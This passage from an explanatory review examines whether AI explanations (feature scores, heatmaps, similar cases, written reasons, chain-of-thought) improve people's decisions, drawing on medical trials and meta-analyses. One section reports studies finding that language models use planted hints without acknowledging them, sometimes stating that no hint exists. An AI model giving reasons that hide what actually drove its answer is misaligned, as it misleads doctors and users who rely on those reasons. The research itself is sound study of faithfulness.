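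A bottleneck's score for a feature can also carry information unrelated to the feature's name. Suppose the dermatologists at one clinic place a ruler beside moles that already worry them. If developers train both stages together, the first stage can learn to output 0.92 for an irregular border with a ruler and 0.88 for one without. The second stage can then learn to treat scores above 0.90 as a much stronger sign of melanoma. The screen shows "irregular border" in both cases, so the doctor can't tell that the ruler changed the prediction. Mahinpei and colleagues warned of this kind of leakage in 2021.

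Leakage makes corrections misleading too. When the doctor sets the border value to 0, she also erases the signal from the ruler, so the answer may change more than the border alone would justify.

Developers can reduce leakage by rounding every value to 0 or 1 before the second stage. The model then can't distinguish a slightly irregular border from a very irregular one, which may make it less accurate. Combinations of zeros and ones in a long list can also still encode hidden information. Developers can check for leakage more directly by editing the ruler out of the photographs and seeing whether the diagnosis changes while the features on the screen stay the same.

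## Does it help to give the reasons in sentences?

A list of detected features leaves the doctor to work out how they add up to a diagnosis. A sentence can explain the connection: "The lower left lung is cloudy and the patient has a fever, which suggests pneumonia." She can read a natural-language rationale like this without training, but she can't tell from the wording how closely it follows the classifier's calculation. That depends on how the software produced the rationale.

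### Three sources of written reasons

The simplest way to produce the sentences is with a template, a set of fixed phrases that software fills in with the features that have the highest attribution scores. *Stakeholder-centric explanations for black-box decisions* (Haas, Hegestweiler and colleagues, 2024) describes one at the car manufacturer BMW. Dealers ask BMW to help pay for repairs that the warranty doesn't cover. A model recommends what share of the cost to pay, and an assessor decides. SHAP scores each of 26 features of the request, such as the car's age and mileage, and the template lists the ones that raised or lowered the recommendation most. A template could do the same with the named features in a concept bottleneck.

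These sentences are as faithful as the scores behind them. Haas and colleagues tested the scores by replacing features with random values, starting with the highest-ranked. The model's error rose sharply at first and then levelled off, as it should if the ranking is right. They also made tiny changes to 100 requests, such as adding a month to the car's age. The recommendation and the top two features almost never changed, but the ranking of the top five changed for about half of the requests. Two nearly identical requests could therefore come with different reasons. The sentences also give only the order of the features, so an assessor can't tell whether the first counted slightly more than the second or ten times as much.

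A second approach is to train a language model to write reasons for a classifier's answer. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) built such a system for chest X-rays. One network converts the image into a 7 × 7 grid of features, and a classifier uses the grid to choose a diagnosis. The language model receives the grid and the diagnosis, and writes a sentence to justify the diagnosis. It learned to do this from sentences in radiology reports that link a finding to the evidence for it.

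The language model and the classifier receive the same image, but the language model has no record of how the classifier used it. Its sentence is roughly what a radiologist would have written about such an image after making that diagnosis. If the classifier relied on a metal marker in the corner, the sentence may still mention a cloudy lung, because radiologists write about lungs. The language model also writes reasons for a diagnosis when the diagnosis is wrong. The explanation is even less connected to how the classifier reached its answer if developers just paste that answer into a general-purpose chatbot and ask for an explanation.

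In the third approach, one language model produces both the answer and the reasons. Developers often ask it to reason step by step, which they call chain-of-thought. The model writes one word at a time, and each word depends on the input and on everything written so far. If *x* is the input and *c* the written reasoning, the answer is *y* = *M*(*x*, *c*), so the reasoning can affect the answer, but the model can also ignore *c* and answer from *x* alone. A concept bottleneck can't do this, because its answer is *h*(*c*), which depends only on *c*. If the model gives its answer before its reasons, the reasons can't have affected the answer.

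### A preference for text

Haas and colleagues asked 23 people involved in BMW's process, including assessors, developers and managers, to choose among two texts and two charts showing the same SHAP scores. About half chose one of the texts, which weighed the features supporting the dealer's request against those opposing it. Only a quarter would have picked it by chance. The researchers had expected less interest in text.

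Participants also agreed that the explanation increased their trust and would lead them to follow the recommendation. These answers are evidence of what they liked, but the survey didn't measure their decisions. Those would have been hard to score because nobody knows what the right payment would have been. Haas and colleagues warn that greater trust could lead assessors to rely on the system too much.

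### The LMU Munich trial

The most favourable evidence on decisions comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial led from LMU Munich. The trial included 101 radiologists in the United States with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist saw the same 20 patient cases, taken from a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI scans, and the radiologists typed their diagnosis instead of picking it from a list.

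Twenty-four radiologists worked without AI. The others each saw GPT-4's responses to one of three types of request: for a diagnosis (24 radiologists), for the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification of each (30), or for a diagnosis with a step-by-step explanation (23). Doctors call the list of five a differential diagnosis. The trial ran in late 2025 but used a version of GPT-4 from early 2024, so newer models might give different results.

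| What radiologists saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI (95% confidence interval) | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 75% | +5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25.0–30.6% |
| Differential diagnosis | 65% (first on the list) | +2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63.3–80.0% |
| Step-by-step explanation | 80% | +12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 30.4% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation was correct. Even the "diagnosis" group saw some explanation, since the output it was shown averaged 63 words and often paraphrased the case.

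The most important comparison here is between the first and last rows. Radiologists given step-by-step explanations scored 7.2 percentage points higher than those given the diagnosis alone (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2, p = 0.040). This gain over the prediction alone is larger than the gain from heatmaps for neurosurgeons or from named features for dermatologists, though the interval barely excludes zero.

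Some of the gain came from better advice. Asking GPT-4 for steps increased its correct answers from 15 to 16 of the 20 cases, and each case makes up five percentage points of accuracy. Radiologists followed correct advice about nine times in ten, so the extra correct answer could account for up to 4.5 of the 7.2 points gained. It probably accounts for less, because some radiologists would have solved that case despite wrong advice.

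Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this advantage in two ways. First, they used a statistical model to adjust for whether the advice and explanation were correct, and the step-by-step group still did better (p = 0.016). Second, they looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. On these, radiologists scored 94.0% with steps, 95.8% with the differential diagnosis, 89.6% with the diagnosis and 77.6% without AI, and the steps had no significant effect. They point out that this second analysis drops the cases where the format mattered most. When they separately adjusted for the radiologists' experience and computer skills, the step-by-step group's advantage over the diagnosis group was no longer significant at the usual level (p = 0.081).

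The paper concludes that explaining the reasoning helps doctors find and correct the AI's mistakes. In the trial, it helped more than giving a differential diagnosis, but not more than giving the diagnosis alone. The two figures for the diagnosis alone, in the first row, average about 28%, against 30.4% for the step-by-step group. LMU München's press release, *Medizinische Diagnosen*, warns that both terse answers and bare lists can encourage misplaced trust, but in this trial only the lists did.

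Radiologists' responses to faulty explanations give a second reason to doubt that they were checking the steps. GPT-4 sometimes reached the right diagnosis with a faulty explanation, and radiologists who checked the reasoning should have accepted the diagnosis less often in these cases. With step-by-step explanations, they accepted 94.0% of right diagnoses when the explanation was faulty and 90.8% when it was correct.

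Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the differential diagnosis did so badly when its first suggestion was wrong because a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop considering anything else. Another possible reason is that the list served as an argument for its first diagnosis. In the printed example, GPT-4's output included reasons why each of the other four was less likely than the first.

GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, so there was no complementarity. The radiologists found all the formats about equally helpful, although their accuracy varied with the format.

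### When the reasons are persuasive and wrong

In Kayser and colleagues' experiment, participants were more likely to follow wrong advice when it came with written reasons. The 85 participants were mostly doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but weren't radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays: 20 with the AI's diagnosis alone, 20 with a Grad-CAM heatmap added, 20 with a written reason and 20 with both. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI was right on 70%, and told participants that each format came from a different AI.

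Across all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly among the four formats. When the AI was wrong, people who saw only the written reason were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than with a heatmap and 7.3 points less than with both. The text made people more willing to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. It helped when the AI was right but its explanation was relatively poor, raising accuracy by 6.6 points over heatmaps.

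Three radiologists had rated how much correct information each explanation contained, so the researchers could separate good explanations from bad ones. The most troubling result is that when the AI's diagnosis was wrong but its explanation was relatively accurate, people were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than when they saw no explanation. An explanation can correctly describe a shadow on the lung but attribute it to the wrong disease. In one such case, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs and gave an explanation that the radiologists had rated highly.

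Participants ranked text explanations first on average and heatmaps last, below no explanation at all. They thought the AI was 17% less accurate with heatmaps than with text, although its accuracy was the same. Kayser and colleagues suspect that the confident, human-sounding language made people trust the AI too much. The language model had learned that tone from radiologists.

Written reasons increased overreliance among non-specialists but not among the radiologists in the LMU trial, which may be because non-specialists are easier to persuade. The LMU trial also had no group that saw only the diagnosis, so it could have missed some of the effect. Neither experiment showed that written reasons help people reject more wrong answers than the diagnosis alone does.

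Laypeople checking facts were misled more severely. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people online to judge whether claims were true. Other people had used Wikipedia to write the claims, which were meant to be deceptive. Each participant judged 20 claims in one of five conditions. The explanations came from a 2023 version of ChatGPT, which was given ten relevant Wikipedia passages and judged 78% of the claims correctly.

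| What people saw | All claims | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | – | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for and against | – | 73% | 56% |

People were about as accurate overall with explanations as with passages, and they took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation were less accurate than those who had no help. They spent about as long on these claims as on the others, so they don't seem to have noticed anything suspicious. Asking ChatGPT to argue both sides removed most of this harm, but it lowered accuracy by 14 points when the one-sided explanation would have been right.

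The experiment can't show how much of the harm came from the reasons, because every one-sided explanation also gave ChatGPT's verdict and no group saw the verdict alone. People might have followed the word "false" just as readily without the reasons.

### Does the model use the reasons it gives?

So far we have asked whether the reasons were true of the patient or the claim. Whether they are faithful to the model is a separate question, and researchers test it by planting a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) gives a typical version:

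1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. Ask again, adding "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C", where C is chosen at random from the other options.
3. Keep the questions where the model switches to C.
4. Check whether its written reasoning mentions the professor.

Only the hint changed, so it probably caused the switch. If the reasoning doesn't mention the hint, it leaves out something that affected the answer.

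In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that language models followed biased cues in the question and wrote plausible reasons that never mentioned them. Those models predate today's reasoning models, which write long notes before they answer. In 2025, Anthropic tested two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found that both often failed to mention a hint in the question that they had used. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that they acknowledged some kinds of hint as little as 25% of the time. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that some models write that they see no hint in the question while using one.

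Newer results are more mixed. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a test where three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, though the test used only one kind of hint. It also cites evidence that a model's notes may be more faithful than the answer the user sees. This matters for decision support because a doctor usually sees only the answer. A follow-up to Anthropic's study, covering 12 models, also found that models acknowledged hints at different rates in their notes and in their answers. But the notes may also be unreliable. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* describes a 2026 study of models' internal numbers, which found that some models settle on an answer early and then keep writing reasoning that no longer affects it.

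*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful even if it doesn't mention the hint. For example, the professor's opinion might lead the model to write down facts that favour C, and those facts might then lead it to answer C. The written reasoning would be incomplete, but it would still show steps that led to the answer. Checking for a mention of the professor can also mislead because a model can mention a hint that had no influence. The paper's experiments used small models, with three to eight billion learned numbers.

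Incomplete reasons may be enough to mislead a doctor. Suppose the note that comes with an X-ray says "probable pneumonia", and the model copies this diagnosis but cites only the cloudiness of the left lung as its reason. The doctor reads the answer as a second opinion, although it partly repeats the note. The planted-hint experiments used general-knowledge and reasoning questions, so we don't know how often this happens with scans.

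### Can an unfaithful reason still help?

Arguably, the doctor needn't care whether the stated reason is how the model reached its answer. "The lower left lung is cloudy" is a claim about her patient that she can check on the screen. If she had overlooked the cloudiness, it is useful evidence regardless. Annotations on brain scans seem to have helped doctors in this way. Stefan Feuerriegel, one of the LMU researchers, similarly says in the press release that a good AI answer is checkable as well as correct.

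How much a checked reason should change a doctor's mind depends on how easily a language model can find true reasons for a classifier's wrong answers. Suppose the classifier is right in 80% of cases, odds of 4:1, and the language model finds a true supporting observation for 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. If the doctor checks the observation and it is true, the odds become 4 × 0.9/0.3 = 12:1, so the answer is 92% likely to be right. If the observation is false, the probability falls to 36%. These figures don't depend on whether the observation is faithful to how the classifier reached its answer. A more skilful language model might find a true observation for 80% of the wrong answers too. A true observation would then raise the odds only to 4.5:1, and the probability from 80% to 82%.

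In Kayser and colleagues' experiment, wrong diagnoses generally came with less accurate explanations, so checking the explanations could have helped people spot errors. But even in the cases where the quality of the explanation matched the correctness of the diagnosis, people who saw text alone were slightly less accurate than those who saw no explanation. In these cases, people were 7.1 points more accurate with text and a heatmap than with text alone. Perhaps the heatmap showed them where to look, whereas a fluent sentence on its own didn't prompt them to check the image again.

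People can also detect only some kinds of mistake. When Si and colleagues' participants overruled a wrong explanation, the most common reason (41%) was that it contradicted itself. One explanation called a claim about a burial in New York false, then gave facts that supported it. Anyone can spot this by reading carefully. But ChatGPT also wrote that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in career wins, when he ranks fifth, and readers can't detect that error from the sentence alone. Several participants said they knew nothing about the topic and simply trusted ChatGPT. A radiologist can check an explanation much better than they could, because she has the scan in front of her and the training to read it. A medical student is somewhere in between.

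Unfaithful reasons are hardest to defend when the doctor wants to learn when to trust the classifier. If the classifier's answers depend on a metal marker but its sentences always mention cloudy lungs, she will find many of the sentences true and conclude that it is good at recognising cloudiness. She may then rely on it for an X-ray from another hospital, where nobody uses the marker.

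## Does any format win when the studies are compared?

Written reasons improved radiologists' diagnoses in one trial and misled people checking facts in another, and the other formats have similarly mixed records. We can't rank the formats by comparing these results directly, because the experiments also differed in their tasks, their participants and the accuracy of the AI. A meta-analysis removes some of these differences by comparing each explanation with the control group in the same experiment. It then averages the gaps, giving more weight to those measured more precisely.

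### How much does an explanation add on average?

Haag included only experiments that tested feature attribution, counterfactuals or examples, showed the explanation while people worked on the task, and measured how many of their decisions were right. Each kind of support had to be given to a separate group, because someone who has already judged cases without an explanation may do better the second time just from practice. Haag also left out studies where people only predicted the classifier's answer. Two people screened the papers independently, starting with 786 database records and then following citations in both directions. They ended up with 27 articles containing 33 studies.

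In the comparison with the AI's answer alone, which covers about 7,700 people, the average gain is 0.09 standardised mean differences (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). To convert this into accuracy, we have to assume how much individual scores vary. Suppose each person judges 20 cases and would get 75% of them right in the long run. Luck alone would then give their scores a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. With that spread, a gain of 0.09 equals 0.9 points, or one extra right decision in about 110, and the interval runs from 0.1 to 1.6 points. If scores varied twice as much, the gain would be 1.8 points. By the same conversion, the AI's answer and an explanation together add 5.2 points to people's unaided accuracy.

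If scores follow a bell curve, whatever their spread, a random person with an explanation would outscore a random person without one about 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% if explanations had no effect.

A single experiment has little chance of detecting such a small effect. Researchers comparing two separate groups would need about 1,900 people in each to have an 80% chance of finding it. If an experiment with 30 doctors finds no significant difference, the explanation may still have helped or harmed by this much.

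The true average is probably smaller. Haag checked each study for weaknesses that could bias its result, such as not describing how people were assigned to groups or excluding participants after assigning them. The 17 studies at low risk of bias had an average gain of 0.05 (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.14), or half a point of accuracy with our assumed spread. The four at high risk averaged 0.28, and without them the overall estimate falls to 0.07 and its interval includes zero.

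Some control groups saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw a confidence score, and Haag combined the two. A useful score makes it harder for an explanation to improve on the control group's results, so the average mixes easier and harder tests.

### Does one type do better than the others?

Haag also calculated the average gain over the AI's answer alone for each type of explanation.

| Type of explanation | Average gain | 95% confidence interval |
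|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

The studies don't show that any one format is best. Only feature attribution has a statistically significant gain over no explanation, but the gap between it and examples is just 0.04. A rough calculation from their intervals gives a range of about −0.18 to 0.26 for that gap, so examples could be considerably better or considerably worse than feature attribution. Haag's test of all three types together gave a p-value of 0.49, which means that differences at least this large would appear about half the time even if the types were equally good.

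The categories are also broad. Feature attribution includes heatmaps over images, but also highlighted words in reviews and scores for a borrower's characteristics. The counterfactual category includes anchors, which are almost the opposite of counterfactuals because they give conditions under which the AI's answer would stay the same, such as "income above £50,000, whatever the other details". In one of the included papers, Alufaisan and colleagues (2021) used anchors in both experiments. We can therefore learn very little from the estimate of −0.02 about showing a doctor an altered X-ray.

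### Is the medical evidence different?

Ud Din and colleagues reach a more definite conclusion in their review of medical imaging studies. They found that examples had the most consistently positive results and named features had promising results, while heatmaps rarely improved diagnoses. They judged the 51 studies too different to average, so they based this conclusion on reading and classifying the results.

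About two thirds of those studies (33 of 51) had ten or fewer clinicians, and the reviewers rated about 60% as having a high risk of bias. In 21 of the studies, researchers only asked clinicians for their opinions or had a few specialists inspect the explanations.

The reviewers call the experiment by Mertes and colleagues with altered chest X-rays the strongest evidence for examples. Its 118 participants helped it get a low-risk rating, but the rule behind that rating is about the number of clinicians, and almost all the participants were laypeople. The results also don't show whether the altered images improved anyone's decisions. Ud Din and colleagues also write that counterfactuals did better on every measure, including trust, although the advantage in trust over LIME wasn't significant. The other main evidence for examples comes from Cabitza's two experiments, with sixteen and ten doctors.

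The case for named features has similar gaps. None of the ultrasound, gastroenterology and prostate scan studies described earlier shows that named features improve decisions more than the classifier's answer alone. Chanda and colleagues' experiment with dermatologists is better evidence, but it isn't among the 51 studies.

By contrast, some of the better studies tested heatmaps, including Jin and colleagues' experiment with 35 neurosurgeons and a trial in a working emergency department, where 45 doctors didn't change their diagnoses. Examples and named features may therefore look better partly because fewer demanding studies have tested them. This is a serious possibility because the weakest studies in Haag's results reported more than five times the gain of the strongest.

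The review's count of successes also credits explanations with gains that came from the AI's prediction. Ud Din and colleagues classify 23 of the 34 studies that explicitly measured decisions as positive. They cite the experiment with the neurosurgeons as an example, although nearly all of the gain there came from the prediction alone. Elsewhere in the review, they use the same experiment as evidence that heatmaps add nothing.

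The six studies that explicitly tested whether explanations protect people from the AI's mistakes also had conflicting results. The two from Cabitza's team had positive results, two found harm, one had mixed results and one found no effect. In one of the studies that found harm, ten clinicians went along with the AI 86% of the time. Six small studies aren't enough to show which type of explanation is safest.

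### Why the two syntheses disagree

The two syntheses disagree partly because they include different kinds of experiment and measure different things.

| | Haag | Ud Din and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Classification in any field | Medical imaging |
| Participants | Anyone | Clinicians, with exceptions such as Mertes and colleagues' study |
| Designs | Separate groups only | Any, including surveys |
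| Outcomes | Share of decisions that were right | Accuracy, trust, understanding, usefulness, preference and safety |
| Compared with | No support or the AI's answer alone | No support, the AI's answer alone, another explanation or nothing |
| Method | Weighted average | Classification and discussion |

Haag's rules would exclude the main evidence for examples in the medical review, because Mertes and colleagues asked people to predict the classifier and Cabitza's sixteen doctors served as their own comparison group. The rules would also exclude the experiments with neurosurgeons and dermatologists, which are among the best medical evidence we have. Doctors are hard to recruit, so researchers often ask each one to judge cases with and without the explanation. Haag avoids practice effects by requiring separate groups, but loses many such experiments.

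Ud Din and colleagues excluded useful evidence for a different reason. Their search found an experiment in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with numerical features reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions. The reviewers mention this result but left the study out of their synthesis because people, not software, had designed the explanations. That rule is sensible for a review of explanation software, but it removes the largest experiment they found on whether doctors use such displays to catch mistakes.

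The conclusions may also be compatible. Haag's interval for examples extends to 0.27, or 2.7 points of accuracy with our assumed spread. A benefit of that size could be real in medical imaging without showing up clearly in an average across many fields. But the medical review has too little good evidence to show that the benefit exists.

### Evidence from other reviews

Haag's small average agrees with Schemmer and colleagues' (2022) earlier meta-analysis of nine articles. According to Haag, they also found a small gain over the AI's answer alone, but theirs wasn't statistically significant. The two results aren't independent, because the meta-analyses share some articles.

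A simple count of medical studies gives a similar result. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* covers 13 studies of how explanations affected performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found that people did worse than with an AI that gave no explanation. A small study can miss a modest benefit and so be counted under "no effect".

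*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. People with AI did better than people alone, by a standardised mean difference of 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. Neither giving an explanation nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference to either result. Even if an explanation adds Haag's 0.09, that wouldn't close the gap of 0.23, and some of these systems already gave explanations.

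Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered much more. When people alone were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from Cabrera and colleagues. People identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% and the AI 73%, but together they scored 69%. This may be because people who are good at a task are also better at recognising when the AI is wrong.

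Two years later, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis with 420 papers on generative AI, such as language models. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (−0.35). This time, the gain over people alone was larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

This apparent reversal doesn't isolate the effect of explanations, because it comes from comparing different experiments, and an AI that gives explanations may also be more accurate. Suppose one group of studies used an AI that was right 85% of the time and explained its answers, while another group used an AI that was right 75% of the time and didn't. People would probably gain more in the first group even if nobody read the explanations. The gain is also measured against people who had no AI, so it includes the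 benefit of the AI's answer. Vaccaro and colleagues call these analyses exploratory and didn't correct for the number of factors they tested. AI agents also selected the studies and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only small samples. The same comparison in their 2024 work has similar weaknesses, so its lack of a significant result isn't good evidence that explanations do nothing.

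### Two explanations, one task

Direct comparisons avoid many of these problems, because people judge the same cases with the same AI and only the explanation differs. A team at Johannes Kepler University Linz in Austria compared explanations by having people tell edible mushrooms from poisonous lookalikes, a task where mistakes can be fatal.

Leichtmann, Humer and colleagues first tested a combined explanation in *Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior* (2022). They asked 410 people to imagine gathering mushrooms for a stew with the help of an app. For each photograph, the app listed the most likely species with their probabilities and showed whether each was edible. Participants then judged whether the mushroom was edible and whether they would pick it. Half of them also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap and photographs of similar mushrooms (nearest neighbours).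 This half made significantly more correct decisions than the other half. Some participants also received a general lesson on how the AI worked, but it had no significant effect.

The team repeated the comparison at an arts festival in Linz. *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust* describes how visitors searched an artificial forest for model mushrooms and scanned codes on them with a tablet. The team used data from 328 visitors, who also made better decisions with explanations, although some of the earlier findings about trust were not replicated. Most of the visitors who had seen explanations and talked to the team said they had mainly looked at the similar photographs, and many had found the heatmap hard to use.

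Neither experiment could separate the effects of the heatmap and the photographs. *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* (Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2022) therefore tested explanations separately with 501 people online. Different groups saw the similar photographs, the Grad-CAM heatmap or a new kind of heatmap that linked highlighted areas to named features of mushrooms. Similar photographs improved people's decisions the most, and Grad-CAM helped less than the team had expected.

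The benefit varied from mushroom to mushroom. Explanations helped most when they reassured people about a right answer or raised doubts about a wrong one, for example with a heatmap that highlighted only the background. The average benefit therefore depends on which images the researchers choose. Suppose an explanation raises accuracy by 10 points when it points people in the right direction and lowers it by 10 points when it doesn't. If it points the right way for 70% of the images, average accuracy rises by 4 points. If it does so for only 40%, average accuracy falls by 2 points. The team deliberately chose images with both reassuring and worrying explanations, so an app's users might see a different mix.

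Haag's average probably already includes these experiments, since Haag lists all three papers among the references, so they shouldn't count as extra evidence.

Nguyen and colleagues found that people did better with similar photographs than with Grad-CAM when judging ordinary ImageNet photographs, but not when judging dog breeds. Similar cases have a reasonable record in direct comparisons with heatmaps, at least among people judging everyday photographs. It is less certain that doctors would benefit as much, since Ud Din and colleagues note that direct comparisons between types of explanation are rare in medical imaging.

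### Does the explanation have to fit the task?

Cognitive fit theory is one way to account for these mixed results. Iris Vessey proposed it in 1991 to explain why graphs work better for some tasks and tables for others. A graph makes it easy to see whether sales are rising, but a table is better for finding the exact figure for March. When the display doesn't match the task, people have to convert the information in their heads, which takes effort and causes mistakes.

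Haag applies the theory to explanations. Someone distinguishing two similar mushrooms has to compare them, so photographs of each species suit the task. A heatmap shows which part of the mushroom affected the AI's answer, but the person still has to know what that part looks like in the other species. A doctor looking for a small fracture mainly needs to find it, so a mark on the X-ray may help more than pictures of other patients' bones. On this account, the same explanation can help with one task and hinder another, so we shouldn't expect any type to be best overall.

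A single medical job can contain both kinds of task. To stage a cancer, radiologists find the tumours on a scan and then apply rules about their size and spread. In interviews for *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, radiologists said that one type of explanation helped them check individual tumours but didn't explain the stage well enough. Another followed their clinical reasoning more closely and explained more, but took more mental effort. These are impressions, not measurements of accuracy, but they suggest that one display may not suit every step.

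The theory explains past results more easily than it predicts new ones. Similar photographs helped with ImageNet but not with dog breeds, although both tasks involved comparing pictures. We could explain this by saying that the dog photographs were a poor fit because people couldn't see the relevant differences, but if we judge fit only after seeing which explanation worked, no result can count against the theory. Haag didn't measure how well each study's explanations fit its task, so the meta-analysis doesn't test the theory either.

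Haag's data may even count slightly against it. If fit had large effects, the gain from explanations should vary widely between experiments. Among the 68 comparisons of explanations with the AI's answer alone, about half of the variation was beyond what chance would explain. When Haag removed the five most unusual results, that share fell to 15%, while the average gain barely changed. Removing unusual results is bound to make the rest look more alike, and those five may be the cases where fit mattered most. Still, the other 63 comparisons look more like a small effect that is similar across tasks than a mix of large benefits and large harms that cancel out.

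A better test would specify in advance which format should suit which task. Researchers could give people two tasks, finding small fractures and telling similar species apart, and randomly assign them to see heatmaps, similar cases or only the AI's answer. Cognitive fit theory predicts that heatmaps will help more with the fractures and similar cases more with the species. If one format helped more with both tasks, its quality would be a more likely reason than its fit to the task.

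## Why does the same explanation help one user and mislead another?

An explanation has to suit the reader as well as the task. In August 2026, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) announced two experiments on skin diagnosis that tested the same four formats on lay people and primary care doctors. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026) reported that lay people trusted a language model's explanations whether they were right or wrong, while doctors did best with the AI's prediction alone. The results appeared in *Nature Medicine*, and a preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), gives detailed figures.

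In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training decided whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole, once with the AI's help and once without it. The AI was right on ten of the 12. Everyone saw its answer and confidence score, and three of the four groups also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap, similar images with the same label as the AI's answer, or reasons written by GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of help changed people's accuracy by.

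| What lay people saw | All images | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence score | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heatmap added | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images added | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written reasons added | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Formats that helped people more when the AI was right also hurt them more when it was wrong. We would expect this if the explanations made people follow the AI more often without helping them judge its answers. The formats didn't differ significantly in overall accuracy, but when the AI was wrong, written reasons hurt accuracy significantly more than showing its answer alone (p = 0.035).

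Someone who accepted every answer from this AI would have scored 83%, while people with its help averaged 75.8%, so following it was a reasonable strategy. If the effects in the table stayed the same, written reasons would beat the answer alone whenever the AI was right on more than about 58% of images. But most of the improvement came from harmless moles, where accuracy rose by about 11 points. Harmless moles and melanomas were equally common, so accuracy on melanomas, which are more dangerous to miss, can only have risen by about one point.

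One of the misleading explanations concerned an unusual-looking but harmless mole that the AI had called a melanoma. GPT-4V wrote that the two halves of the mole did not match in shape. Asymmetry is a textbook sign of melanoma, and a lay person can see in the photograph that the mole is lopsided, but she doesn't know that harmless moles can be lopsided too. Xu and colleagues found that the written reasons rarely cited signs that were absent, but often cited signs that were unclear or only partly present.

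They suggest that similar images might be safer for the public because comparing pictures takes more effort than accepting a story. Their results give this little support, since people who saw similar images lost more when the AI's answer was wrong than people who saw only the answer and its score. Every similar image had the label the AI had chosen, so people saw no examples of the alternative.

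### Were the doctors harder to mislead?

In the second experiment, 153 primary care doctors had a much harder task. They looked at photographs of 34 possible skin conditions and typed up to three diagnoses for each photograph, without the patient's history. Working alone, they put the right diagnosis first 11.5% of the time. The AI was right on about 79% of the images, and its help raised their accuracy by 21.5 percentage points on average.

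The gain was about 26 points with the answer and score alone and 17.7 points with written reasons. The claim that doctors did best without an explanation rests on this difference, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.268). The 95% confidence interval runs from written reasons being 20.7 points worse to 4.4 points better.

Wrong answers from the AI hardly changed the doctors' accuracy. Xu, the lead researcher, told Zewe that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a non-expert uses the explanation to form an opinion. That may be true, but these doctors also had little accuracy to lose. Each saw two or three wrong answers from the AI. If they would have got 11.5% of those cases right on their own, each had only about 0.3 correct diagnoses to lose. A doctor who swapped her own wrong diagnosis for the AI's would have been misled, but her score would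 not have changed. The lay people were right about 70% of the time on their own, so bad advice could lower their scores much more.

A fairer comparison is between the doctors and 320 medical students who did the same task. The students relied on the AI more than the doctors did, whether it was right or wrong, which supports the idea that expertise protects people. However, one measure of deference is weak. Xu and colleagues counted people as deferential if they answered incorrectly on every image that the AI got wrong. With two such images, someone who is right 60% of the time without help would get both wrong 16% of the time without deferring to the AI, compared with 4% for someone who is right 80% of the time. The measure therefore partly reflects low skill, which also weakens their finding that the most deferential people were the least accurate without help.

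Written reasons may also have helped the doctors judge which of their diagnoses were right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with written reasons, compared with 0.08 without the AI. A doctor who knows which of her diagnoses are likely to be wrong can refer those patients to a specialist. For lay people, written reasons weakened the link between confidence and accuracy when the AI was wrong.

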